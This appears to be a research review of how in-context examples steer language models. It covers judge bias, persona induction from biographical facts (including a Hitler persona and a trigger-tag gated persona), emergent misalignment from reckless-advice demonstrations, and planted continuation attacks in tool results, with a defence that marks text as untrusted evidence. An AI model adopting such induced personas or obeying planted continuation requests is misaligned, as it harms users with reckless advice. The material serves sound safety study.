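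*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison that Mann and colleagues lack. It tested two models on 194 Italian cards from Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using the words most closely associated with it. When the prompt left out the forbidden words, Gemma-3-4B gave a valid description for 34.0% of the cards, and gpt-oss-20b, with its reasoning switched off, for 24.7%. Listing the words raised these figures to 91.2% and 72.2%. With reasoning switched on, gpt-oss-20b reached 97.4%. Naming the forbidden words therefore helped, even though they are words a model would be likely to use in a description. Rana's model may have found it harder to comply because it could answer with only one word, while a Taboo player can use up to 30.

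A ban can affect a model's answer even when the model obeys it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as a request to describe an arctic scene without mentioning a white bear. The answers avoided the forbidden terms but were slightly closer to them in meaning than answers to prompts with no ban (by 0.012 on a similarity scale). When told not to mention self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. The forbidden concept was also easier to detect in the model's activations than when the prompt didn't mention it, but harder than when the prompt asked for it.

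Negative wording itself may not be the main problem. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested instructions that required an exact count. One wording with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 points compared with a positive instruction, but another "avoid" wording did about as well as the positive one. Just moving the target later in a positive instruction lowered compliance by 18.2 points.

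### Conditions that make negative examples safe or risky

Unwanted examples are most dangerous when nothing marks them as unwanted. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol on extending programs in which all the existing code followed the wrong convention. Without guidance, none of 60 runs adopted the right one, as expected, since nothing told the models to prefer it. With a good code example, 38 of 60 runs adopted it, and with a written rule, 59 did. A developer who can't remove bad precedents from the context should therefore state the rule rather than rely on a good example to outweigh them.

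Marking an example as bad doesn't always help. In one persona experiment, harmful answers labelled as negative examples had no effect. Marked mistakes seem safest when each one appears beside a correct answer to the same question and the difference is clear. They are risky when the model has to review a first answer and the examples contain far more errors than it actually makes. Marked mistakes on their own also give the model little information about what to do instead.

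Prohibitions are riskier when they oppose a stronger habit. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed coding rules 9.3 points less often when the rules went against the models' defaults. It suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", because a bare prohibition leaves the model to suppress its usual solution. A prompt that forbids something can easily name the alternative as a precaution.

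Mistakes can also be useful without appearing in the prompt. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025) looks up questions that a model tends to get wrong and uses them to select similar questions with correct answers, which are the only examples the model sees. The case for keeping mistakes out is stronger in training. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) found that a small model trained on insecure code surrounded by warnings wrote such code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% before training.

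The firm could apply the contrast design by pairing a bluffing reply with an honest reply to the same question. It would also need pairs that show the opposite mistake, in which the assistant wrongly claims not to know the answer and the better reply gives it. The evidence for such pairs comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it is uncertain whether they would work as well for candour.

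## Judging experiments: when earlier cases shift the standard

Even a correct example can mislead a language model by changing how it judges the next case. Suppose a model marking essays out of 10 gives an average essay 6 when it marks that essay alone. If it marks ten excellent essays first and then gives the average essay 5, the mark has moved away from the earlier marks, which is called contrast. If it gives the essay 7 instead, the mark has moved towards them, which is called assimilation.

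Psychologists used both terms for human judgement long before language models existed. In experiments from the 1950s, people lifted a reference weight and then judged how heavy other weights felt. Their judgements shifted towards a reference slightly heavier than the other weights, but away from a much heavier one. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) notes that researchers have since found both effects in the judging of sports and television talent contests.

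To tell the two apart, an experiment needs marks for the same essay in three conditions. The figures here are invented:

| Pattern | Alone | After ten excellent essays | After ten poor essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Assimilation | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| General shift | 6 | 7 | 7 |

In the last row, marking other essays first makes the model more generous, whatever their quality. A teacher who tried only excellent essays would mistake this for assimilation. Without also having the essay marked alone, a teacher could see that excellent and poor essays have different effects, but not which of them changed the mark.

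### Threshold priming

The best evidence of contrast in language models comes from tests in which they grade search results. Human assessors who see irrelevant documents first tend to score later ones more generously, an effect called threshold priming. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested four models for this effect, using ten search queries and passages with known relevance ratings from 0 to 3. Each batch opened with passages rated either 3 or 0 and closed with passages rated 2, which were the same in both versions. The model scored the whole batch in one response.

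Averaged over the ten queries, the closing passages received these scores:

| Model | Four opening and four closing passages: after relevant | After irrelevant | Eight opening and eight closing passages: after relevant | After irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

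The opening passages changed GPT-4o's scores by 0.6 to 0.8 points on a scale with only four levels. But the effect reversed slightly for Llama-2-70B in the longer batches. It also reversed for GPT-4o on one query about Medicare, where the model gave higher scores after relevant passages in two of the three batch sizes tested.

Chen and colleagues did not have the models score the closing passages alone, so we can't tell from their results whether the relevant passages lowered the scores or the irrelevant ones raised them. The closing passages all deserved a 2, and in the short batches GPT-4o's scores were closer to that after irrelevant passages. The batch format may also have contributed. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which compares ratings given singly and together, cautions that asking for a list of ratings in one response could by itself lead a model to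 spread them across the scale.

### Accumulated verdicts

Many firms save money by having a model judge one item after another in a single conversation. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts shift later ones, which it calls an accumulated message effect. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. They judged each of 63 items alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts. These earlier verdicts were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. The study normally ran each combination ten times, making 84,088 calls in total.

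In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the most common verdict differed from the one the model gave with no history. The figure was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because the answers are partly random, but Temkit doesn't estimate how many.

A history of earlier verdicts shifted a model's judgments more than twice as much on items where its verdicts had varied without a history as on items where they had always been the same (0.36 against 0.15 on a standardised scale). The length of the history made no clear difference, which would fit an S-shaped dose curve only if the curve had already levelled off by five verdicts. However, a separate test of Llama 3.2 3B found a larger shift after 50 verdicts than after five.

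The direction of the shift is much less clear, because the paper's formula and its text disagree. The formula is

bias score = P(target verdict | history) − P(target verdict | no history)

The target is "yes" after a mostly-yes history and "no" after a mostly-no or balanced one. After a one-sided history, a negative score therefore means that the model moved away from the history's verdict. But Temkit describes the negative scores as a move towards "no" and concludes that models conform to their earlier answers. The two readings imply different changes in the rate of "yes":

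| History | Average score, in points | Change in "yes" by the formula | Change in "yes" by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −11.3 | +11.3 | −11.3 |
| Balanced | −10.1 | +10.1 | −10.1 |
| Mostly "yes" | +5.3 | +5.3 | +5.3 |

By the text's reading, this is assimilation. By the formula's, "yes" became more common after every kind of history, which is a general shift.

The paper's details support the formula. In five worked cases, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected a rude or inflammatory comment ten times out of ten with no history, but approved it ten times out of ten after mostly-no verdicts. The paper scores each case as −1, as the formula requires. Temkit also measured the probability that an answer about code would begin with "yes". It started at 13% in GPT-4.1 Nano and 14% in Llama 3.2 3B, and rose after both mostly-yes and mostly-no histories. After a balanced history, Llama's average score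 on the same code items was −0.45. A "yes" rate that starts near 14% can't fall by 45 points, so the score must mean "no" became rarer.

The overall average score, −5.4 points, doesn't show conformity either. If every history raised "yes" by nine points regardless of its verdicts, the three scores would be −9, −9 and +9, and their average would still be negative, at −3.

By the formula, "yes" rose six points more after mostly-no histories than after mostly-yes ones, which may reflect a contrast effect in addition to the general shift. Temkit didn't test that difference, and because some answers were unreadable, the two averages may not cover exactly the same items. The secure findings are that earlier verdicts can change later ones and that uncertain items are the most susceptible.

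Most of the shift seems to depend on the earlier turns being judgements. When Temkit replaced 50 balanced verdicts on code with 50 factual questions and answers, the average score moved closer to zero, from −0.30 to −0.05 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from −0.45 to −0.18 in Llama.

In another follow-up, the skewed verdicts may have had no effect. Temkit put five verdicts, mostly "no", at the start, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced history of 50. The scores were nearly identical (−0.36 to −0.39), and Temkit concludes that five skewed verdicts are enough to have an effect wherever they appear. But balanced histories of the same length gave the same two models an average of about −0.38.

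### When a visible score attracts

Assimilation is easier to find when the prompt shows a score for the same item that the model has to judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave it a random earlier score below 4. Average scores fell for all eight models, and for seven of them the fall was clear enough to rule out chance variation between texts. The fall was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but less than 0.03 for two of the three Llama models.

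This is weaker evidence of assimilation than it appears, because every earlier score was low. On one text, GPT-4.1 gave about the same lowered score whether the earlier score was 1 or 3.9. The model may have marked the text down because the text had already failed once, not because the earlier score pulled its own toward a particular number. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't include a high earlier score, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

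Their test on company data is more convincing. GPT-4.1 checked 219 messages for compliance with a set of rules, using three labels. When the prompt gave a randomly chosen wrong label as the previous verdict, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and agreement with that wrong label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. A general shift towards one verdict wouldn't easily explain this result, because the wrong label varied from message to message.

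Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that reference answers had a similar effect. They gave models another answer to the same question and its mark out of 5. When that mark was between 1 and 4, three of the five models tended to give the answer under review a similar mark. A reference with full marks distorted the scores much less and led to some of the closest agreement with human markers.

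The directions may differ because a model treats a score for the same item as evidence of that item's quality, but uses other items as a standard of comparison. A human marker might reasonably do the same. This explanation doesn't fit majority-label bias, where the model's answer moves towards the labels of other items.

### Whether demonstrations cause contrast

The experiments on threshold priming and accumulated verdicts test few-shot steering only indirectly. The models in the relevance experiment scored the opening passages themselves, and Temkit's histories imitated a working session instead of showing the model how to judge. The few experiments that do use scored examples don't settle which way the examples shift a model's judgements.

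Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, came closest to testing whether earlier cases shift a judge's standard. GPT-5.4 scored four answers to each of 1,753 questions, and a result counted as correct if the best answer got the highest score. Adding one scored example to the prompt raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8% when the example was a poor answer, and to 72.4% when it was a good one. An example from an unrelated category did as well as the good one.

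These small gains are compatible with contrast, assimilation or neither. If an excellent example lowered all four scores by a point, the same answer would come first and accuracy wouldn't change. The gains disappeared when Lail and Markham averaged eight scores for each answer, which suggests that the example mainly reduced random variation.

Examples can shift a model's whole marking scale. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marked essays too harshly until the prompt included marked essays. Their marks then moved much closer to the human scale, but their ranking of the essays still bore almost no relation to that of the human markers, who barely agreed among themselves. In Li and colleagues' work on a financial assistant, a single example of a 4-point answer changed the scores of unrelated answers, though they don't report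 whether those scores rose or fell.

Contrast is therefore poorly established as a reason for demonstrations to backfire, though it remains plausible, including for conduct. Suppose the firm that wants its assistant to admit ignorance uses only extreme examples, such as questions about next week's lottery numbers. An obscure question about tax law might then look answerable by comparison, and the assistant might bluff more often than with no examples. The inference account predicts the same failure, but because the examples also fit the rule "admit ignorance only about things nobody can know".

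A direct test would ask a model the same borderline questions after extreme demonstrations, after borderline ones and with none. Even if the extreme demonstrations backfired, that wouldn't show which account was right. The equivalent test for a grader would compare the average score it gives the same answers after strong examples, after weak ones and with none.

### A fresh context for each item

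Temkit mainly recommends judging each item in a new conversation, so that neither earlier verdicts nor the order of the items can affect the outcome. This method costs more, because the firm pays to process the instructions again for every item. Temkit suggests reserving it for decisions where a wrong verdict is expensive, or for items on which the model's probabilities show that it is uncertain.

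The evidence for fresh contexts concerns consistency more than accuracy. Temkit measured how far the model's verdicts moved from the ones it gave with no history, but those baseline verdicts could be wrong. A model that is too strict with no history will be equally strict in every fresh conversation.

Temkit advises firms that must judge items in batches to mix items likely to pass with items likely to fail. The results give this advice limited support. Balanced histories moved verdicts almost as far as mostly-no histories did. When three models judged all 21 items on a topic in one conversation, the mixed order still shifted their verdicts from the fresh ones, while a sorted order produced no significant average shift. "No" became much more common as the sorted batch went on, but this was expected because the bad items came last. Temkit acknowledges that this test can't separate the effect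 of the history from the difficulty of the items.

Leaving the old score out of the prompt is simpler and more reliable than instructing the model to ignore it. Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and revision details. This removed the average loss of accuracy on the compliance messages. On a numerical scoring task, however, the earlier score still lowered the result by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. Step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63.

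In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried giving the model a personality instead. Telling Llama-3-70B to act like a very open-minded person narrowed the gap between batches in all eight set-ups, but the same approach narrowed it in only two of eight for GPT-3.5. They didn't measure whether the scores became more accurate.

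Starting a new conversation also doesn't remove influences that are part of the task. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, so a fair comparison requires showing each pair in both orders. Demonstrations in a grader's standing prompt are likewise present in every new conversation. If they set the standard too high, the grader will apply the same high standard to every item, even when it judges each one separately.

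## Persona experiments: what character the examples suggest

Examples in a prompt can also suggest what kind of character is answering. If all the firm's demonstrations show its assistant admitting ignorance, a model may answer as a timid assistant would, hedging even about opening hours. Such a persona can affect answers on topics the examples don't cover, so most of the known results are off-target effects, though a few are backfires. Researchers mostly use extreme characters, such as a dictator, because the change from the usual assistant is easy to detect.

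### Harmless facts about Hitler

In the best-known experiment, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, 2026) used existing questions and first-person answers about Adolf Hitler's life, on topics such as his birthplace, favourite music and daily habits. Each answer was true and harmless, and none identified him by itself. The researchers put varying numbers of these facts in the prompt and then asked the model ten further questions. Five were about identity, such as the model's name and year of birth. The other five were open questions on unrelated matters, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

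The model answered each question 20 times, in separate conversations, giving 100 identity answers and 100 open answers for each number of facts. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the open answers for alignment from 0 to 100, with low scores for harmful or hostile answers.

With about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time, and with 15 it almost always did. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, which included science and daily life, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74, partly because the persona made little difference to many of the answers. (The post also gives 20 to 30 for Llama with 32 facts, which doesn't fit the 53.) GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler at most about 90% of the time, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

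Copying can't easily explain these results. The prompt didn't contain Hitler's name, and facts about his taste in music contain no opinions on gender roles, the subject of another open question. The inference account predicts that a model will go beyond its examples in this way.

The fall in alignment is an off-target effect. The facts made the model answer as the man they described, and the views it expressed on other subjects also changed.

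Kim, Berczi and Ududec (2026) extended the experiment to nine personas and thirteen models. Persona adoption passed 50% within 3 to 10 facts. Models fully adopted harmless figures with almost no misalignment, but they expressed harmful figures' characteristic views in up to 80% of answers to unrelated questions. Whether a model misbehaves therefore depends on which character it adopts.

A developer who checked the examples one at a time would miss this problem. Content filters flagged 3% of the prompts made up of biographical facts, compared with 24% to 33% of prompts that gave an equivalent direct instruction. The developer would have to read the examples together and ask what sort of person would give all those answers.

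### Examples that had no effect

Berczi and colleagues took their facts from an earlier study of fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's weights). Other data from that study, about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds, produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 examples in the prompt. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt can bring out a persona only if it is coherent and common in the model's training data. A great deal of text describes Hitler, but few characters are known for the names they use for birds.

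This fits the theory that examples pick out concepts a model already has, but Berczi and colleagues proposed it after seeing which data failed. Their other results show that the effect of the examples also depends on the model. Examples based on the murderous robot of the *Terminator* films made GPT-4.1 give evil answers about 44% of the time after one example, and 70% to 79% of the time with more. Llama reached only about 30% with 32 examples, although it had taken on the Hitler persona more readily than GPT-4.1 had. Facts about American presidents had an intermediate effect, and with 32 examples, 40% to 60% of the models' answers were related to the president.

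Examples that are much less informative than a biography can also have off-target effects. In Abram's *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026), demonstrations consisting of five numbers with strong cultural associations shifted a model's output on unrelated prompts, but only if the model was capable enough. In Radmard's *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (2025), models inferred a persona from yes-or-no answers to nonsense questions and acted on it when answering safety questions. One variant had the opposite effect, which Radmard suggests might reflect a "defensive" persona. The bird names may therefore have failed because the models couldn't work out what they implied, and a more capable model might respond to them.

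### Counter-examples that strengthened the persona

Berczi and colleagues also used examples for the opposite purpose, to make a model answer as the normal assistant again. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. They added counter-examples to the prompt in which an AI assistant, speaking as itself, answered the same kind of biographical question. In one, the assistant was asked whether it wears glasses and replied that it has no physical form.

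In large enough numbers, the counter-examples partly worked. The copy from the second pass identified as Hitler 71% of the time without them, and they recovered 68% of the alignment it had lost. The copy from the fifth pass identified as Hitler 99% of the time without them, and they recovered only 14%. But smaller numbers of counter-examples backfired in the strict sense. In the copies from the first and second passes, the model identified as Hitler more often with four or eight counter-examples than with none. This happened with both numbers in both copies, so it is less likely to be due to chance than a single result would be.

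Berczi and colleagues think the layout was responsible. A list of short biographical questions and answers looks like the data that gave the model its persona, so the list may bring out the persona before the content of the answers has much effect. A calculation with invented figures shows how this could work. Suppose the log-odds of the persona start at 0.9, which is a probability of 71%. The familiar layout adds 1.5 once, while each counter-example subtracts 0.15.

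| Counter-examples | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the persona | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0 | −2.4 |
| Probability of the persona | 71% | 86% | 77% | 50% | 8% |

Adding more examples eliminates the backfire in this calculation, but it made the backfire worse with the firm's medical demonstrations. A developer who finds that the first few examples do harm therefore can't tell from that result alone whether to add more or stop. If the layout really causes the early rise, rewriting the counter-examples in a different form should remove it.

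The other backfire involved a persona that a model adopts only when a particular marker, or trigger tag, appears. Berczi and colleagues first showed that a prompt can create such a persona without any training. They mixed tagged facts about Hitler with an equal number of untagged answers from a normal assistant. The model identified as Hitler almost every time the next question had the tag, but stayed closer to the assistant when it didn't. Moving the tags to the assistant's answers reversed the pattern.

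The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to have a persona gated by a tag and tried to remove it with counter-examples. The model identified as Hitler 60% of the time when the tag was present. Counter-examples that carried the tag reduced this to 0%, a fall far too large to be chance. Counter-examples without the tag appeared to backfire, raising it to 72%. If each figure rests on 100 answers, as elsewhere in the study, this 12-point rise has a standard error of nearly 7 points, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in fourteen.

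Berczi and colleagues propose that the model holds two beliefs about its persona, one for prompts with the tag and one for prompts without it. Untagged counter-examples change only the belief about untagged prompts, so they leave the gate intact. This explains why the counter-examples failed to help, but not why the persona became more common.

A simple Bayesian calculation predicts a slight fall in how often tagged questions produce the persona. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model gives a weight of 40% to "always the assistant", 10% to "always Hitler" and 50% to "Hitler only when the tag is present". A tagged question then produces the persona 60% of the time. Untagged answers from a normal assistant are evidence against "always Hitler". If they rule it out completely, the rate on tagged questions becomes 50/90, or 56%. A rise to 72% must have some other cause. The layout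 may be responsible too, because the fine-tuning had combined the Hitler facts with the model's own ordinary answers, and a prompt full of ordinary answers may resemble that mixture.

Counter-examples worked only when they included the same marker as the situation they were meant to correct. If the firm's assistant bluffed only on questions submitted through a web form, examples written as ordinary chat might not stop the bluffing.

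### The role-play objection

A reader of the post who tried to repeat the experiment suspected that the model was only following an implicit instruction to play a part. The reader gave 15 of the facts to Llama 3.3 70B, followed by a question about gender roles. One answer included a remark that the user seemed to be piecing together a profile of someone, and another described that person's likely views from an outsider's perspective.

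Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that personas induced by examples are largely role-play. They argue that role-play is one way of adopting a persona, not an alternative to it, because the model still takes on the figure's characteristic behaviour. The reader had also listed all the facts in a single user message, whereas Kim and colleagues presented them as earlier turns of the conversation. A model has more reason to treat facts as information about somebody else when the user supplies them in a list.

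Two later studies support the view that these personas are shallow. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used biographical facts to give Llama 3.3 70B the personas of 15 historical figures, including Darwin. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to distinguish true statements from false ones. They tested it on false statements that the figure would have believed, such as that a substance called the aether carries light, and on false statements on similar topics that the figure would have rejected. Under the persona, the probe scored the figure's own mistakes as slightly closer to true than the other false statements, but still far from true. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that examples change what a model says but have little effect on what it represents as true, though they acknowledge that the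 probe may measure how plausible a statement sounds.

The other study, *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), measured separately how fully a model identifies as a persona and how far its values move towards harm. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books, but refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. GPT-4.1 answered the same question in character when a two-sentence system prompt assigned the persona. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed when given the examples. No combination of model, persona and method produced a large shift in values without the model also adopting the identity.

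Most of these measurements used only eight answers to each test question, and the results depended heavily on how the questions were worded. One effect fell from 80% to 0% when the team replaced a leading question with an open one. The choice of question may also explain why GPT-4.1's alignment fell in the original experiment but its values barely changed in this one. Asking the model what it would do as ruler of the world encourages it to answer in character, while asking it for harmful help also tests whether it will refuse.

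The off-target effect is still present if the model is role-playing, since a user who asks about gender roles reads the same answer either way. But role-play suggests that the effect may not extend to everything the model does, and that asking the model to drop the role may end it. In *Personascope*, models generally did drop their in-context personas when asked.

### The same advice as a demonstration or a document

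Harmless facts produced harmful answers only when they pointed to a harmful person, but harmful examples can have a similar effect without pointing to anyone in particular. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found that examples of bad behaviour on a narrow subject led models from four families (Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen) to give misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions. Researchers had previously produced this broad misalignment by fine-tuning models or altering their activations.

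Such a prompt exposes the model to harmful text and also presents that text as the way an assistant has been answering. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects by showing a model the same eight harmful answers in two ways. When the answers were presented as demonstrations, each followed the question that had prompted it, and the prompt ended with a space for the model's own reply. When they were presented as documents, they appeared word for word as excerpts to consult, without the questions. Continuation framing means presenting text as behaviour to carry on instead of material to consult.

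The example answers gave reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. For each subject, Liu and colleagues drew ten sets of eight examples and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 questions after each set. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the replies, and a reply counted as broadly misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

| Subject of the advice | Shown as demonstrations | Shown as documents | Difference |
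|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 points |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 points |

The difference was positive in all 20 sets, ranging from 11 to 44 points. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. After the documents, it said the feeling was normal and suggested learning a few basic phrases.

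Some of the 64 questions concerned money or physical danger, where reckless advice might count as staying on the subject. On the 35 questions left after excluding these, the demonstrations still produced misaligned answers 29% of the time for finance and 31% for sports, while the documents produced them less than 2% of the time. The demonstrations also produced more misaligned answers than the documents on a new set of 35 questions with four different layouts. Their rates were higher there, at 53% to 68%, because the questions came from a collection designed to bring out bad traits.

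Human raters confirmed the result. Two people each rated 320 replies without knowing which prompt had produced which reply, and a third settled their few disagreements. They found misalignment in 31.3% of the replies after finance demonstrations and none after finance documents. For sports, the figures were 26.3% and 1.3%. Agreement between the two raters was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and agreement between the model judge and the final human labels was 0.87.

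Broad misalignment here is an off-target effect, because the examples showed reckless advice about money or sport and the change appeared in answers about loneliness and philosophy. The comparison also differs from a signed effect because it set the examples against documents instead of an empty prompt. This makes little practical difference, since in a related test Gemini gave no broadly misaligned answers out of 256 when it had no added context.

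### Which part of the framing matters

Demonstrations differ from documents in several ways, so Liu and colleagues varied the format step by step. They used one set of finance answers and collected 128 replies for each version.

| How the prompt presented the harmful answers | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
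| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout did not cause misalignment by itself, since a label that gave the layout another purpose removed almost all of the effect. Documents also had no effect until the prompt asked the model to imitate them, and then they produced more misalignment than the demonstrations did. The open space at the end of the demonstrations apparently had the same effect as an explicit request to imitate them.

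The request itself might have caused the bad answers. To test this, Liu and colleagues wrote a safe counterpart to each harmful document, within two words of its length, and tested both kinds of content with both framings. The table shows the results on the 35 unrelated questions.

| Content and framing | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, as evidence | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful, to be continued | 54.3% | 54.3% |
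| Safe, as evidence | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe, to be continued | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Only the combination of harmful content and continuation framing had much effect. In a related test, a written description of a misaligned character worked as well as examples, producing misaligned answers 69% of the time for finance and 42% for sports. This fits persona inference, because a model should behave similarly whether it infers a character from examples or is given a description of one.

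But ordinary instruction following would also explain much of it. A model that obeys a request to continue earlier behaviour will act harmfully or safely depending on what that behaviour was. Liu and colleagues accept this and don't claim to have identified the internal mechanism. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, they found a direction in the activations that corresponded to the combination of harmful content and continuation framing. Pushing the activations along or against it didn't reliably change the model's behaviour, so the direction may be a by-product rather than a cause.

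Instruction following is a less satisfying explanation for the plain demonstrations. They showed only bad financial or sporting advice, with no explicit request, so the model still had to infer something general enough to cover loneliness. The instruction "be reckless" would be enough, without a full character. An experiment could test whether the model inferred an instruction or a character by looking for a trait that usually accompanies recklessness but isn't part of it, such as boastfulness.

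### Earlier replies and tool results

Developers often give a model a record of earlier work, which can include its own replies and results from tools it has called, such as a search engine. Liu and colleagues put the harmful answers in real message histories, either as the assistant's earlier replies or as tool results. The final user message asked the model to continue in the same manner in some tests but not in others. Each figure is the rate of broad misalignment over 105 replies.

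| Model and subject | Assistant's replies, no request | Assistant's replies, with request | Tool results, no request | Tool results, with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the request wherever the answers came from, while Grok mostly followed it only when they were the assistant's own replies. The difference in Grok is large, but the test used only three sets of examples and seven groups of questions, and it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

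The model judge probably undercounted misaligned replies in these conditions. One human rater checked 80 replies from this and later experiments, a sample chosen to include difficult cases. The rater agreed with the judge on all 14 replies it had labelled misaligned and found 20 more. Among the sampled replies where Gemini was asked to continue, the rater labelled all 11 misaligned, while the judge labelled only 2.

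The low rates without a request are surprising, because a developer might expect invented turns, which nothing marks as examples, to be the stronger method. On the same 35 questions, demonstrations in a single message had produced misalignment more than half the time, yet Gemini was almost unaffected when the same kind of advice appeared as its own earlier replies. However, Liu and colleagues didn't set out to compare the two methods, and the final messages may have differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues' biographical facts did work as earlier turns, without any request to continue. The history may have mattered more there because questions about a speaker's identity depend directly on who has been speaking.

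Continuation framing also mattered when the documents came from a search. Liu and colleagues built a collection with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents and gave Gemini the same eight search results under evidence and continuation framings. On questions about the documents' subject, continuation framing raised the rate of unsafe answers from 1.0% to 18.8% for finance and from 2.6% to 54.5% for sports. For finance, the effect on unrelated questions was much weaker, at 4.5% of coherent answers compared with none, and was not statistically significant.

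### Marking material as evidence

If the problem is that the model treats supplied text as behaviour to continue, a developer could tell it that the text is something else. Liu and colleagues tested a system message that labelled a block of supplied text as untrusted evidence. The block was written to make the model continue harmful behaviour, through either a direct request or a false claim of authority. They tested each user message with and without the system message.

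| Kind of attack | Finance, without and with the message | Sports, without and with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 53.3% → 0.0% | 49.5% → 0.0% |
| False authority | 40.0% → 0.0% | 56.2% → 0.0% |

With the system message, Gemini gave no broadly misaligned answers out of 105 in any of the four cases, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. A second version, which relied on tags around the untrusted text, also reduced the rate to zero. With the tags but no system message, the direct requests still produced misaligned answers nearly half the time.

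The protection didn't stop the model from using the text. In a separate check, it had to extract a code that appeared only in the untrusted block, and it succeeded in all 64 attempts under each protected condition. Without the system message, one attack reduced its successes to 15 out of 64.

This is good evidence that clearly stating what the text is for can prevent the off-target effect in one model. It doesn't establish a general defence, because Liu and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, without letting an attacker adapt to the message. The message also changed two things at once, since it described the text as evidence and did so from a position the model prioritises. A developer who wants the model to imitate some examples would have to keep them outside the marked block. The experiment didn't test whether those examples would have less effect.

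### Models that showed no difference

Only some models showed a difference between demonstrations and documents. In Grok 4.1, the difference was 10.9 points for finance and 12.5 for examples of common false beliefs. In Kimi K2.5, it was 6.2 points for false beliefs and almost zero for finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no broadly misaligned answers in either condition.

Those last three models were included only in a small screening test, with 32 replies for each combination of subject and format. Zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, which is roughly Grok's rate. The test therefore rules out an effect as large as Gemini's in these models, but not a modest one. Older open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent difference either, even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

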